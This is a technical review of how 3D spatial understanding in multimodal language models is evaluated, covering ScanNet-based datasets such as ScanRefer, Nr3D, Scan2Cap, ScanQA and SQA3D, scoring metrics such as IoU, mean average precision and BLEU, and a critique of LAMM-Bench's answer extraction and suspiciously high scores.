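# Evaluating 3D Understanding in Large Multimodal Models for Embodied and Autonomous Agents

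## What 3D understanding is and why an agent needs it

In computer vision and robotics, 3D understanding is the ability to use sensor data to identify the objects in a space, their positions, their sizes and their spatial relations, and to use that information from any position in the space. Much recent work tests this ability in multimodal models, which are large language models that also take in images, video or 3D data. The tests matter most for embodied agents, such as household robots, vehicles and simulated characters, which perceive and act from a position in a physical or simulated world. Their errors can cause failed actions as well as wrong answers. For example, a robot that misjudges the distance to an object can miss it when trying to pick it up.

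Suppose someone asks a household robot for the cup behind the kettle on a kitchen island. The island may hold four cups, so the robot must first work out which one the speaker means. Researchers call this grounding, which means finding the object that a description refers to, usually by giving its 3D box. Words alone often don't identify the object. *M3DBench* (Li, Chen et al., 2023) gives the example of a room with several wooden chairs, where "wooden chair" could refer to any of them.

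The robot also needs the cup's position in metres, because "on the island" is precise enough for driving to the cup but not for grasping it. In *From Perception to Action*, Felicia, Bryant and colleagues (2026) distinguish matching words to pictures from understanding geometry in metric terms. They also sort tasks by scale, with grasping below one metre, where centimetres matter, and moving through rooms and buildings at one to a hundred metres. A ten-centimetre error would probably ruin the grasp but hardly affect the drive across the kitchen.

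The kettle also stands between the robot and the cup, so the robot may see only the cup's handle, or none of the cup at all. It then has to rely on an earlier view or move to where it can see the cup, and once it moves, most of its descriptions of the scene are out of date.

### Self-centred and scene-centred directions

Suppose the robot starts at (0, 0) on the kitchen floor, facing north, with the kettle at (0, 2) and the cup at (0, 2.3), where the first number is metres east and the second is metres north. The cup is 2.3 m straight ahead, behind the kettle. The robot then drives round the island to (2, 2.3) and turns to face west. Neither object has moved, but the cup is now 2 m straight ahead with nothing in front of it, and it is to the right of the kettle.

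Directions and distances measured from the observer are egocentric, or self-centred. The review *Challenges for identifying the neural mechanisms that support spatial navigation* defines egocentric distance as the length of the line from observer to object, and egocentric direction as the angle between that line and the observer's heading. The pair (0, 2.3) belongs to an allocentric, or scene-centred, frame. It stays the same wherever the robot goes, so the robot can use it to remember where the cup was, but it needs the egocentric direction and distance to reach for the cup.

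Converting room coordinates to the observer's coordinates takes a subtraction and a rotation. If p is a point in room coordinates, o is the observer's position, and R is a matrix whose columns are the observer's right, down and forward directions, then the point's coordinates relative to the observer are p′ = Rᵀ(p − o). *Allocentric Perceiver* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs this calculation outside the model and gives the model the resulting coordinates as text, because models do the conversion badly by themselves.

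Part of the difficulty is that spatial language is ambiguous. Researchers use "allocentric" for room coordinates, but also for the viewpoint of another person or of an object with its own front. *AlloEgo-VLM* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sofa that faces the observer and the request "Find the plant right of the sofa". In normal English, this could mean the observer's right or the sofa's right, which are opposite sides. A robot that always assumes its own viewpoint will sometimes choose the wrong plant. Many test builders avoid this problem with situated questions, which state where the asker stands and which way they face because the answer depends on both.

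Wang and colleagues also tested the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B without images on ViewSpatial-Bench, a set of direction questions from the camera's viewpoint and from other viewpoints. Without the image, the model did 14.8% worse on camera-view questions but 1.1% better on questions that required another viewpoint, so the image didn't help it with the second kind. They attribute this to training captions that rarely say whose left or right they mean, so that what the camera shows conflicts with the answer. Another possible explanation is that the model was close to guessing on the other-viewpoint questions with or without the image.

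### Four abilities that benchmarks often merge

The cup request draws on four abilities: perceiving objects and their sizes, relating objects to one another, taking another viewpoint, and planning. Li and colleagues give sample questions that cover all four. One is about the size of an object near a marked point, and the reference answer is a coffee table 1.1 m long, 0.5 m wide and 0.25 m high. Another is whether the sofa is closer to the table or to the armchair. In the third, the asker is by an armchair, facing the coffee table, and the object on the left is the door. The planning question is where to go for fresh air, and the answer is again the door.

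A model could answer the fresh-air question correctly without any information about the room, because doors and fresh air often appear together in ordinary text. This is a shortcut, a way to reach the right answer without using the ability the test is meant to measure.

There is some evidence that these abilities are distinct. *SpatialTree* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides them slightly differently, into perception, mental mapping (which includes viewpoint-taking), mental simulation (which includes planning) and action. It scored 13 models on 27 sub-abilities. Across models, scores on the basic perceptual skills correlated only weakly with one another, while scores on the higher-level tasks rose and fell together. These correlations are rough because there were only 13 models, several from the same families. The paper's training experiment is better evidence. Extra training on distance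 questions raised a model's scores for geometry by 3.2 points and for goal-directed actions by 3.4, but lowered its scores for basic spatial relations by 5.8 and for locating objects by 4.6.

An average score doesn't show any of this. In the same results, two models from 2025, Seed1.6-Vision and GLM-4.5V, have nearly equal overall scores of 35.7 and 36.0. GLM-4.5V scores higher on open exploration (49.7 to 39.0), but Seed1.6-Vision scores higher on memory (41.5 to 34.1). The overall score also depends on weights that Xiao and colleagues chose, and other weights could reverse the two models' order.

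Benchmarks also cover spatial reasoning unevenly. *Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sorts several dozen benchmarks by the kind of reasoning each requires. Most focus on relations in a fixed scene, such as what is next to the table. Most questions with numerical answers are counting questions, and few require an estimate of a distance, a size or an angle. A model can therefore do well on many benchmarks without estimating how far away anything is.

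### How a room reaches a language model

A language model reads a sequence of vectors, called tokens, so a scene such as a kitchen must be converted into tokens before the model can answer questions about it. The most direct 3D form is the point cloud, a set of points with x, y and z coordinates, and often colour, that records the surfaces of an object or room. Laser scanners and depth cameras produce point clouds natively. For indoor benchmarks, the points usually come from a scan, which is a 3D reconstruction of a real room captured with a moving depth camera, and very often from the ScanNet collection. The software uses each pixel's measured depth and the lens parameters to place a point at the right distance in front of the camera, then uses the recorded camera position to place that point in the room. It combines the points from thousands of frames into one cloud.

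A point cloud of a room contains hundreds of thousands of points, far too many for a language model to process one by one. *SpatialLM* (2025) describes the usual solution. A neural network called an encoder takes N points of six numbers each (three for position, three for colour) and returns K feature vectors, with K much smaller than N. A projection layer, in this case a small two-layer network, then converts those features into the same kind of vectors the language model uses for words. The language model takes these vectors and the question as input and generates an answer. A 3D language model is a multimodal model trained to answer in words about 3D data, usually point clouds.

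Point clouds keep shape, position and true size, but *An overview of 3D Vision-Language Models* (Lobo, Matias and colleagues, 2026) notes that they capture appearance poorly. The print on a jar or the pattern on a cup may therefore be lost. The encoder loses more information. Several well-known 3D language models (LEO, Chat-3D and Chat-Scene) divide the room into objects and compress each object into a single token, according to *The Point, the Vision and the Text* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025). One token can plausibly encode a white cup and its approximate location, but it is much less clear whether it also encodes which way the handle points. *Point Cloud as a Foreign Language for Multi-modal Large Language Model* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the separately trained encoder, whose features do not align with the language model's, so the projection layer has to compensate.

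Scans also make the problem easier because they can include objects that are hidden from a single viewpoint. If the person with the camera walked around the kitchen island, the point cloud already contains the cup behind the kettle. A robot entering an unfamiliar kitchen has no such record.

The alternative is to give the model several ordinary images. These keep colour, texture and writing, and image encoders have learned from far more data than point-cloud encoders, but they capture geometry less well. Liu and colleagues explain that image encoders learn mainly to match pictures with words, so depth order, orientation and measured distance survive only weakly, and features from separate views seldom combine into one consistent representation of the room. Absolute scale is also hard to recover, because a small room close up and a large room far off can produce the same picture. The choice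 of views matters too. If no photograph shows the far side of the kettle, the model cannot infer with any certainty that the cup is there.

Video adds frame order and continuous camera motion, and of the three forms it is closest to what a robot's own camera produces. Models usually receive only a sample of the frames. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, reduced each room's video to 64 evenly spaced frames, which omits any object visible only between two of them.

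Some designs mix the forms, such as *Pts3D-LLM* (2025), whose tokens combine image features for meaning, point-cloud features for shape, and a code for location. Gaussian splatting, which stores a scene as many small coloured blobs that software can render from any angle, ties geometry to appearance more closely than a point cloud does. Lobo and colleagues caution that splatting takes a lot of storage and depends on a good reconstruction.

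Zhang and colleagues gave models the same rooms as text, as images, or as point clouds with images, and measured how often their answers matched the reference answers. On ScanQA, a set of questions about scanned rooms, text-only models averaged 24.3%, image models 31.4% and 3D language models 33.8%. But the 3D models had been trained on questions about 3D scenes, and these text and image models had not. Image models with comparable training scored highest, so the results show no clear advantage for point clouds themselves.

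### How testers score the answers

The standard score for a predicted box is intersection over union (IoU), the volume it shares with the true box divided by the combined volume of the two. If two cubes with one-metre sides are offset by 0.2 m along each axis, they overlap in a cube with 0.8 m sides and a volume of 0.512 cubic metres. Their combined volume is 1 + 1 − 0.512 = 1.488 cubic metres, so the IoU is 0.512 / 1.488, or about 0.34.

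Testers usually turn IoU into a pass or fail, so the result depends heavily on the threshold. A score of 0.34 passes at 0.25 and fails at 0.5. For the one-metre cube, the 0.25 threshold allows a shift of about 26 cm along every axis, which puts the centre of the box about 46 cm off. IoU is also relative to the object's size. A ten-centimetre cup whose box is off by 2 cm on each axis gets the same 0.34, and an error of 20 cm gives zero.

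When the task is to find every object in a room, testers use mean average precision. The model lists boxes with a confidence for each, and the tester checks them from most to least confident. A box counts as a hit if it has the right category and enough IoU with a true box that no earlier hit has matched. After each box, the tester computes precision (the share of boxes so far that are hits) and recall (the share of true objects found so far). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Say a room holds two cups and the model offers three boxes, which in order of confidence are a hit, a miss and a hit. Precision is 1 when recall reaches one half and 2/3 when recall reaches 1, so average precision is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67, about 0.83. The final score is the mean over all categories. Language models that write boxes as text supply no confidence by default, so this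 score is awkward to apply to them.

Answers in words need other measures. Multiple-choice tests report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, which should be compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Exact match is the share of answers identical to the reference answer. It is clear and easy to compute, but it marks "2" wrong when the reference is "two".

Longer answers usually get a text-overlap score such as BLEU or CIDEr, which counts word sequences shared with a reference answer. BLEU averages the share of matching sequences of one to four words, and CIDEr gives rarer sequences more weight. Liu and colleagues show that BLEU can be high for a wrong answer and zero for a correct one. With the reference "The chair is left of the table and green", an answer that changes "green" to "red" scores 0.86 out of 1. One that changes "left" to "right", which would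 send a robot to the wrong side of the table, scores 0.60. "The sofa is in front of the lamp" scores zero against "The lamp is behind the sofa", which means the same thing, because the two sentences share no three-word sequence.

A model-graded score comes from another language model, which reads the answer and rates it. Liu and colleagues expect such a judge to accept the sofa and lamp sentences as equivalent, which is sensible as long as both describe the view from the same spot. If "behind the sofa" instead means the side where its backrest is, the sentences can differ in meaning, and a judge that works only from the text cannot check whether they do.

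### From answering to acting

All these scores suit passive tests, in which the model answers questions about views chosen for it. When a robot fetches the cup, each movement changes what it sees next. Tests with this property are called closed-loop tests. Current systems often split the work. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google reasoning model that directs a four-legged Spot robot to fetch a snack on request. The model plans the steps and monitors progress on video, while separate software controls the movements. Hansen and Xu write that for such robots "accurate spatial reasoning is not enough". The model correctly identified which fifth of a task a robot had reached 57.4% of the time.

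Better question answering does not always go with better robot control. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attached the same small action module to nine multimodal models, trained each on robot data and tested them in three simulators. Models with higher question-answering scores also controlled the robot better in Calvin, but there was no apparent relation in SimplerEnv or Libero. Kosmos-2, the smallest model, came last in Calvin but first in SimplerEnv, where it completed 60.4% of tasks. The exact ranking in SimplerEnv is not very reliable because each model had only 96 trials, and the study did not test the models on physical robots.

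Zhang and colleagues also gave one model extra training on spatial questions. Its score on VSI-Bench, a video test of distances, sizes and layout, improved by about 15%, but its control of the robot in Calvin did not improve. They suspect that controlling a robot requires different visual features from answering questions. As evidence, they trained another model's image encoder to predict robot actions from real photographs and then froze it, and success in SimplerEnv rose from 27.6% to 45.7%. When the same training left the encoder unchanged, success was 28.0%.

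*Robobench* (2025) reports that finer-grained scores were related to control performance in a comparison of eight models. Performance in the Calvin simulator correlated with perception scores. In Libero, the strongest correlation was with affordance, which is knowing what an object allows one to do, such as lifting a cup by its handle. Eight models is a small sample. The useful score also differed between simulators, so a developer choosing a model for the cup-fetching robot would first have to know which simulator, if either, resembles the kitchen.

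## Datasets built for one task at a time

The first datasets that paired language with scanned rooms appeared between 2019 and 2022, before large language models could take in 3D data. Each covers a single task, such as finding an object from a description or answering a question about a room. They share most of their rooms because they all use scans from one collection, ScanNet.

### ScanNet and the price of a scanned room

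*ScanNet* (Dai, Chang et al., 2017) contains 1,513 scans of 707 indoor spaces, including offices, apartments, bathrooms and libraries. Twenty people in several countries made the scans over about a month, walking round each room and filming it with an iPad fitted with a depth sensor. A server turned each recording into a coloured 3D surface, usually in about 11 minutes, and the team discarded scans with visible misalignments.

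A surface like this doesn't show where the chair ends and the floor begins. More than 500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, marked the objects by painting over the surfaces with a mouse and typing a name for each one. Each scan took an average of 22.3 minutes of combined work, or about 560 hours for the whole collection, which has 36,213 labelled objects. In early trials some workers rushed by painting many surfaces with a few labels, so Dai and colleagues made the software reject any label that covered unconnected surfaces.

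The closest earlier collections had 100 and 26 scans, which researchers had labelled themselves. Dai and colleagues explain that anyone can download photographs from the web and label them directly, whereas 3D data takes much more effort to capture and label. Computer-made objects are easier to obtain, but they were a poor substitute for real scans. A network trained on ShapeNet, a library of digital 3D models, recognised 92.5% of complete ShapeNet objects but only 39.5% of ScanNet objects. Training on ScanNet itself raised the latter figure to 74.9%.

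### Finding the object a description refers to

*ScanRefer* (Chen, Chang and Nießner, 2019) added descriptions of objects in these rooms. Mechanical Turk workers saw one object highlighted in its room and wrote at least two sentences about its appearance and position. One description reads: "This is a round bar stool. It is third from the wall." Five workers described each object. Trained students then read the descriptions and picked whatever object seemed to fit. The team dropped 2,823 descriptions because the students picked the wrong object or more than one.

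That left 51,583 descriptions of 11,046 objects in 800 rooms from ScanNet, which had grown by then. The work took 1,929 crowd workers about 4,984 hours, or nearly six minutes for each remaining description.

A model tested on ScanRefer receives the point cloud and the description and must return a 3D box. Its score is the share of boxes whose IoU with the true box exceeds a threshold of 0.25 or 0.5. The first model, which Chen and colleagues built, scored 41.2% at the looser threshold and 27.4% at the stricter one. At the stricter threshold, it found 53.5% of targets that were the only object of their category in the room. It found only 21.1% of targets with others of the same category nearby, a case much closer to the request for one of four cups.

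Chen and colleagues also trained a version on bare object names, such as "trash can", instead of descriptions. In rooms with several objects of the target's category, it scored 20.3% at the stricter threshold, less than one point below the version trained on descriptions. Nearly all the descriptions (98.7%) contain spatial language, so a model that used this language should have gained far more from them. The coarse categories explain some of this. A trash can and a laptop both counted as "others", for example, and the name alone is enough to tell them apart. Oddly, full descriptions helped most when the target was the only object of its category in the room, raising the score from 44.7% to 53.5%.

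Nr3D is a similar dataset, but its sentences come from a game. Achlioptas, Abdelreheem and colleagues, in *ReferIt3D*, paired Mechanical Turk workers as speaker and listener. The speaker saw a room with one object boxed in red and one to five others of the same kind boxed in green, and typed a description of the red one. The listener then had to pick out that object, and the speaker earned a 50% bonus if the listener chose correctly. The game produced 41,503 descriptions covering 707 rooms and 76 kinds of object. A typical one is "The chair closest to the door." About 37% of the descriptions, such as "Looking at bed, the one on the left", make sense only from a certain position.

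*ReferIt3D* gives the model an easier task than ScanRefer in one respect, because it supplies the room already divided into separate objects. The model only has to choose one, so the score is plain accuracy. *Embodied Spatial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as a multiple-choice problem. The first model scored 35.6% and the human listeners 92.2%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the listeners chose among at most six boxed objects, while the model chose among everything in the room. A tenth of the training rooms held about fifty objects or more.

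Supplying the objects also raises the score a lot. *Unifying 2D and 3D Vision-Language Understanding* (Jain, Swerdlow and colleagues, 2025) lists the same model at 24.0% on Nr3D when it has to find the objects itself, even at the looser IoU threshold. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would also have to find the objects itself.

### Describing objects and answering questions

*Scan2Cap* (Chen, Gholami and colleagues, 2020) reverses the ScanRefer task. The model receives only the point cloud and must draw a box around each object and describe it. One sample caption begins "this is a round table. it is between two black chairs." The team needed no new annotators because they used 46,173 ScanRefer descriptions as the reference answers, leaving out the hidden test set.

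The score combines the text with the box. If mᵢ is the text-overlap score of the i-th caption, and uᵢ is 1 when the IoU of its box exceeds a threshold k and 0 otherwise, the total over N objects is

m@kIoU = (1/N) Σ mᵢuᵢ.

Suppose a model captions two chairs. The first caption has a text score of 0.6 and an IoU of 0.7, and the second has a text score of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.4. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the second caption scores zero, so the overall score is 0.6 / 2 = 0.3. The rule sensibly denies credit for a good description of the wrong place, but a low overall score could come from poor boxes, poor captions or both.

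ScanQA and SQA3D consist of questions, again about ScanNet rooms. ScanQA's questions are about the room in general. One might be "What colour is the chair by the window?", with "brown" as the reference answer. Li and colleagues count about 25,000 question-answer pairs, with answers averaging 2.4 words. Testers report exact match and text-overlap scores.

Questions in SQA3D are situated, meaning that each one comes with a position and a direction. A question of this type might be "I am sitting on the bed and facing the window. What is on my left?" By Li and colleagues' count, the dataset has about 26,000 question-answer pairs, and the average answer is 1.1 words long. Because the answers are so short, testers normally score them only by exact match.

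### Where the narrowness came from

Each team built a dataset for only one task mainly because annotation took so much labor, especially writing the sentences. ScanRefer's descriptions, which were only one kind of sentence, took almost nine times as many hours as labelling all the objects in ScanNet.

Cost also explains why the datasets share rooms. A team that reused ScanNet got the geometry, object labels and camera positions for free and only had to pay for the language annotations. But good scores on all five datasets are evidence of a model's ability in only one collection of furnished rooms, which have an average floor area of 22.6 square metres. There is some evidence that performance in one collection doesn't fully carry over to another. In Dai and colleagues' object recognition test, a network trained on SceneNN, the earlier collection of 100 scans, recognised 69.8% of objects in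 new SceneNN rooms but only 48.2% in ScanNet.

The datasets also leave out many small objects. ScanRefer restricts its targets to furniture categories and excludes objects whose reconstructions are too incomplete to recognise. "Cup" is not among the fifty most common labels in ScanNet. A high ScanRefer score is therefore evidence that a model can find chairs, tables and cabinets, but only weak evidence that it can find a cup behind a kettle.

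Streets and moving objects are missing from these datasets mostly because of how the scanning works. The software merges frames from different moments into one surface, so everything has to stay still while the camera moves. A person who walks through the room leaves a smear or disappears. Depth sensors like ScanNet's also rely on infrared light, which sunlight tends to overwhelm. The datasets are therefore of little use for testing autonomous vehicles, which must handle moving traffic in daylight.

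The instructions are probably text-only for the simpler reason that any crowd worker can type a sentence and the small language networks of the time could process it. But people in a real room often point at things, and none of these five datasets lets the user click on an object or show a picture of it.

Testers can mark thousands of short answers automatically, but short answers are also easier to guess. Achlioptas and colleagues already knew that models that answer questions about photographs could often find the right answer from the wording of the question, without understanding the picture.

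One way to cut the cost was to generate sentences from a template. Achlioptas and colleagues did this for Sr3D, a companion to Nr3D, which has sentences such as "the desk that is closest to the door". A program computed the relations from the labelled boxes and produced 83,572 sentences at almost no cost. People given a sample of them found the right object 86.1% of the time, so most of the sentences were usable. But they were monotonous, since about 81% of them concern which object is nearest to or farthest from another, as *Embodied Spatial Intelligence* notes, and only about 5% depend on which way an object faces.

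### Specialist models and the first pooled datasets

Datasets like these led to specialist models. The tasks have different outputs, so each needed its own final stage. The ScanRefer model ranks up to 256 candidate boxes, the Nr3D model picks from a given list of objects, and the Scan2Cap model writes a caption one word at a time. There was also too little data to train one large model from scratch. Jain and colleagues say that 3D data is so scarce and expensive to annotate that no 3D encoder matches CLIP, a widely used image encoder. A specialist could be trained on tens of thousands of examples because its designers had built much of the task into its structure.

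Specialist models can do only the task they were built for. Hong, Zhen and colleagues (2023) argue in *3D-LLM* that such models handle only cases that resemble their training data, and that existing datasets are restricted to one task each. They therefore had a language model write training data for many tasks at once. They report more than 300,000 items, covering captions, questions, grounding, dialogue, navigation and the division of a chore into steps. Li and colleagues later counted 202,000, perhaps because they had only the released part. The scenes and objects came from ScanNet and Habitat-Matterport, two collections of indoor environments, and from Objaverse, a library of about 800,000 single objects.

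Hong and colleagues prompted the language model in three ways:

- They gave a text-only GPT model the names and boxes of the objects in a room, with up to three examples of the kind of item they wanted, and it wrote new items from this list.
- They had ChatGPT ask questions about pictures of a scene from several sides. An image model, BLIP-2, answered the questions, and ChatGPT combined the answers into a description of the whole.
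- They had GPT rewrite existing items of one type as another type.

This removed most of the cost of writing, but the model writing the descriptions had no view of the room. In the first method, GPT receives only the list. The boxes are aligned with the axes of the room and don't record which way an armchair faces, so GPT can't reliably tell what is to the left of someone sitting in it. In the second, any mistake by BLIP-2 can end up in the reference description. Human writers also make mistakes, but the students who checked ScanRefer could catch them because they could see the room, and they rejected about one description in twenty.

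The resulting model beat earlier ones on ScanQA by 9% in BLEU-1, which counts single words shared with the reference answer. Hong and colleagues call ScanQA a "held-out" dataset, but they kept it out of only the first round of training, then trained the model further on it before testing.

Chat-3D, another early attempt, was smaller and covered fewer tasks. Li and colleagues report that it has 57,000 pairs, limited to object descriptions and conversations. Its responses average 49 words, compared with 8 in 3D-LLM and about 1 in SQA3D. Longer responses are better training data for a household assistant, which has to explain things in sentences, but they are harder to score because exact match does not work for a 49-word answer.

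### The case for a single task

A narrow test makes it easier to find out why a model failed. Chen and colleagues tested detection and matching separately on ScanRefer. At the stricter threshold, the full system scored 27.4%. It scored 40.1% when they gave it the true boxes, so that it only had to match the description to one of them, and 54.3% when they kept the detector's own boxes but always chose the best one. So the detector and the matching were both weak, and even perfect understanding of the sentences would have left nearly half the targets without an acceptable box. They could also see which objects the detector missed, since its average precision was 88% for beds and below 1% for pictures on the wall.

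Achlioptas and colleagues separated the steps of the Nr3D task in a similar way. A small network that read only the description identified the kind of object described 93.0% of the time. Another network, which saw only an object's points, identified its kind 64.7% of the time. These separate scores are more useful to a developer than the overall accuracy of 35.6%, because they suggest working on recognition before language. A developer would find it hard to get the same information from a conversation about a room, where one wrong sentence could come from a missed object, a confused direction or a poor choice of words.

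A geometric score also has a fixed meaning. A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half, however the model words its answer, so researchers can compare models built years apart.

*From Alignment to Fusion in 3D Vision-Language* (Qiu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests a new model on all five datasets, along with three others. The model uses shared components for every task, so it is not a specialist in the old sense, but the tests are still the same. The table compares it with an early specialist on each dataset.

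| Dataset | Score | Early specialist | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScanRefer | boxes with IoU above 0.5 | 27.4% | 54.1% |
| Nr3D | correct object chosen | 35.6% | 77.3% |
| Scan2Cap | CIDEr, for boxes with IoU above 0.5 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| ScanQA (one of two test sets) | exact match | 23.5% | 28.2% |
| SQA3D | exact match | 46.6% | 48.7% |

Scores for finding and describing objects have roughly doubled, while scores for answering questions have hardly changed. Part of this difference could come from the scoring rather than from models learning to locate objects but not to reason about them. Exact match rejects correct answers that are worded differently, and later audits found faulty questions and answers in some of these datasets, so even a perfect model would probably score well below 100%.

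The gains in the first three rows also call for caution. Qiu and colleagues trained their model on the training portions of the same datasets, so it had already seen many examples of ScanNet furniture and the annotators' phrasing. On Nr3D, it also received the true outline of every object, as the 2020 model did, so its 77.3% measures accuracy in choosing among objects that had already been located.

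## LAMM-Bench: standard 3D vision tasks put to a language model

Once language models could take point clouds as input, a single model could in principle take all the tests that had each needed a specialized model. Yin, Wang and colleagues were among the first to try this, in *LAMM* (2023). LAMM, short for Language-Assisted Multi-Modal, refers to a training set, a framework for building models and the model they built with it, and the accompanying test is called LAMM-Bench. Developers had mostly evaluated earlier multimodal models through demonstrations and user studies, and Yin and colleagues call LAMM-Bench the first benchmark for such models. It is now mainly of historical interest, but developers of later benchmarks have run into many of the same problems.

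Most of LAMM's data is about images. The training set has 186,098 instruction-response pairs about images and 10,262 about point clouds, which are about 5% of the total. The benchmark has 62,439 image samples from 11 datasets and 12,788 point-cloud samples from three, so 17% of its samples are point clouds. A GPT model wrote much of the training text from captions and labels, without seeing the images or 3D scenes. For standard vision tasks, the team inserted the correct annotations into sentence templates that GPT had written. Li and colleagues found that the 3D responses average 119 words, far more than ScanQA's reference answers. A model trained on them tends to write long answers, which are harder to score automatically.

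### How the model receives a room

The LAMM model turns each point cloud into 256 tokens. A network called PointNet++ groups the points into 256 patches and produces a feature vector for each. CLIP, an image encoder trained on photographs, then processes these vectors, and a projection layer passes the results to Vicuna-13B, an open language model with 13 billion parameters.

256 tokens is a small number for a room. If they were spread evenly over the floor plan of an average ScanNet room, each would cover a square about 30 cm wide, and they have to cover the walls and furniture too. A token can record some detail within its patch, so 30 cm is not a strict limit on accuracy, but a cup would probably contribute only a few points to one patch.

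Training changed only the projection layers and some small matrices added to the language model using a method called LoRA. Images and point clouds each have their own projection layers and added matrices, so the 186,098 image pairs couldn't improve the model's handling of point clouds. In this training, the model learned to connect point clouds to words only from the other 10,262 pairs.

### How the test works

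Each test item consists of a point cloud or image and three pieces of text: a definition of the task, the required form of the answer, and the question. In a grounding item, for example, the task is to locate an object, the answer must be a box written as six numbers between 0 and 1, and the question might ask for the box around a television on the wall. The numbers are presumably fractions of the room's dimensions, so even a perfect box wouldn't show that the model can estimate distances in metres.

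The model answers in ordinary text, and the instructions encourage it to reason before answering. A program then looks for the final answer using a language-processing toolkit and regular expressions, which are search patterns such as "six numbers in square brackets". One sample question asks what stands next to the fridge. The sample response is a long sentence about having examined the point cloud, and the program has to extract its last word, "door". The tester then scores the extracted answer with the usual measure for the task, such as mean average precision for boxes or accuracy for multiple choice.

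### Answer extraction as a source of error

The sample answer to the television question is [0.790, 1.477, 0.219, 0.434, 0.687, 0.3667]. The second number is above 1, which breaks the required format. The format also calls for two opposite corners, normally with the smaller coordinates first, but here two of the last three numbers are smaller than their counterparts. The answer could instead be a centre followed by a width, depth and height, which is also a common format for 3D boxes. The two readings produce boxes with an IoU of only 0.08. The example may have been invented for a diagram, but a program scoring such an answer must choose one reading, and the wrong choice would count a correct box as a miss.

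Yin and colleagues enter "Failed" in their results table for several different problems, which the table doesn't distinguish. MiniGPT-4 failed at counting because it usually didn't give a specific number, which is mainly a problem with the form of the answer. All the models failed at locating the joints of human bodies because their predicted positions were too far off, which is mainly a problem with perception. LLaVA failed at recognising smiles because it answered "yes" every time, which could be a problem with either.

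Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023), some of whom also worked on LAMM, tested in *ChEF* how much this kind of scoring depends on the wording of the question. They showed three models images from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, and varied the question. When the models answered in free text and were scored as in LAMM-Bench, accuracy changed a lot with the wording.

They then tried a method that needs no extraction. The tester lists the possible answers, computes how probable each one is according to the model, and takes the most probable as the model's choice. The measure is perplexity. For an answer made of tokens w₁ to wₙ, it is

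PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ)),

where p(wᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to a token, given the image, the question and the tokens before it. The answer with the lowest perplexity wins. With this method, accuracy was higher for all three models and varied much less with the wording.

The LAMM model scored 80.7% on CIFAR-10 in Shi and colleagues' comparison, against 37.9% in the original paper. It came last of four models in the original, about eight points behind MiniGPT-4, but in the new comparison it was 0.1 points behind MiniGPT-4 and ahead of mPLUG-Owl. Some of the gain probably comes from an easier task, because the new method allows only the ten category names as answers. With free-text answers, a scoring program has to recognise that "Fiat 500L 2012", LAMM's answer to one photograph of a car, is a kind of automobile. The two comparisons may also have used different versions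 of LAMM.

Removing the extraction step helped much less with locating objects. Shi and colleagues turned detection in photographs into a choice among candidate boxes, which they made by shifting and rescaling the true box. LAMM scored 29.6%, where guessing would give 25%. Shikra and Kosmos-2, which had special training in locating objects, scored about 55%, so the test can detect this ability. Extraction may therefore explain much of LAMM's poor classification score but probably not its poor localisation, at least in photographs. Shi and colleagues didn't test point clouds, so the 3D results are unchanged, even though Yin and colleagues now recommend ChEF for evaluating LAMM.

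### The results on scanned rooms

The LAMM model was tested twice on each 3D task, first zero-shot (without any training on that task's dataset) and then after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the same task).

| Task | Dataset | Score | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | ScanNet | mean average precision at IoU 0.5 | 9.3 | 11.89 |
| Grounding | ScanRefer | mean average precision at IoU 0.5 | Failed | 3.38 |
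| Multiple-choice questions | ScanQA | accuracy | 26.54% | 99.89% |

LAMM is the only model in these 3D results, so they don't show whether another multimodal model would have done better.

The zero-shot score on ScanQA is hard to distinguish from guessing. Guessing would give 25% with four options per question and 20% with five, and even with five the model would be only 6.5 points above chance. But a low score might not mean that the model knew nothing about the room. On another multiple-choice test, Shi and colleagues found that LAMM and LLaVA favoured option D over option C, and that Kosmos-2 had trouble matching its answers to the option letters.

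Yin and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned score of 99.89% reflects overfitting, because the 3D dataset is small and its training and test portions differ little. Overfitting in the usual sense, where a model memorises its training examples, would lower its score on new questions, so the similarity between the two portions is the more important part of their explanation.

The model's score of 99.89% is another reason to doubt that it was answering from the rooms. It disagreed with the reference answers only about once in 900 questions, and people who write questions about scanned rooms almost certainly make mistakes more often than that, as ScanRefer's annotators did. A model that relied on the room should disagree with the reference answer when that answer is wrong. Agreement this close suggests that the model had learned to recognise the right option from the text, perhaps because some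 answers were common in training or because the wrong options didn't fit the question. For example, if the question is what is next to the fridge and the options are a door, a pillow, a toilet and a bathtub, the door is the likely answer even without the scan.

The contrast with grounding also suggests that the questions can be answered with little understanding of geometry. After fine-tuning, LAMM scored 3.38 on ScanRefer, while the dataset's first specialist model placed 27.4% of its boxes correctly at the same IoU threshold. The two scores are calculated slightly differently, but the gap is large. A model that understood the layout of rooms almost perfectly would probably be much better at finding a described object in them.

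This isn't conclusive, because writing a box as six decimal numbers is a separate skill. A model could know that the bin is under the desk and still fail to write coordinates precise enough for an IoU of 0.5. A more direct check would be to train the same model on the questions and options without the rooms. If it still scored close to 100%, the rooms would be unnecessary for answering the questions.

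The detection scores may be wrong altogether. *3DBench* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which shares an author with LAMM, calls LAMM's performance under IoU scoring "questionable" and reports that later corrections put its success rate below 1%. *3DBench* doesn't explain what the error was or which tasks it affected. The LAMM paper also gives two different zero-shot scores for detection in photographs, 7.20 in one place and 4.8 in another.

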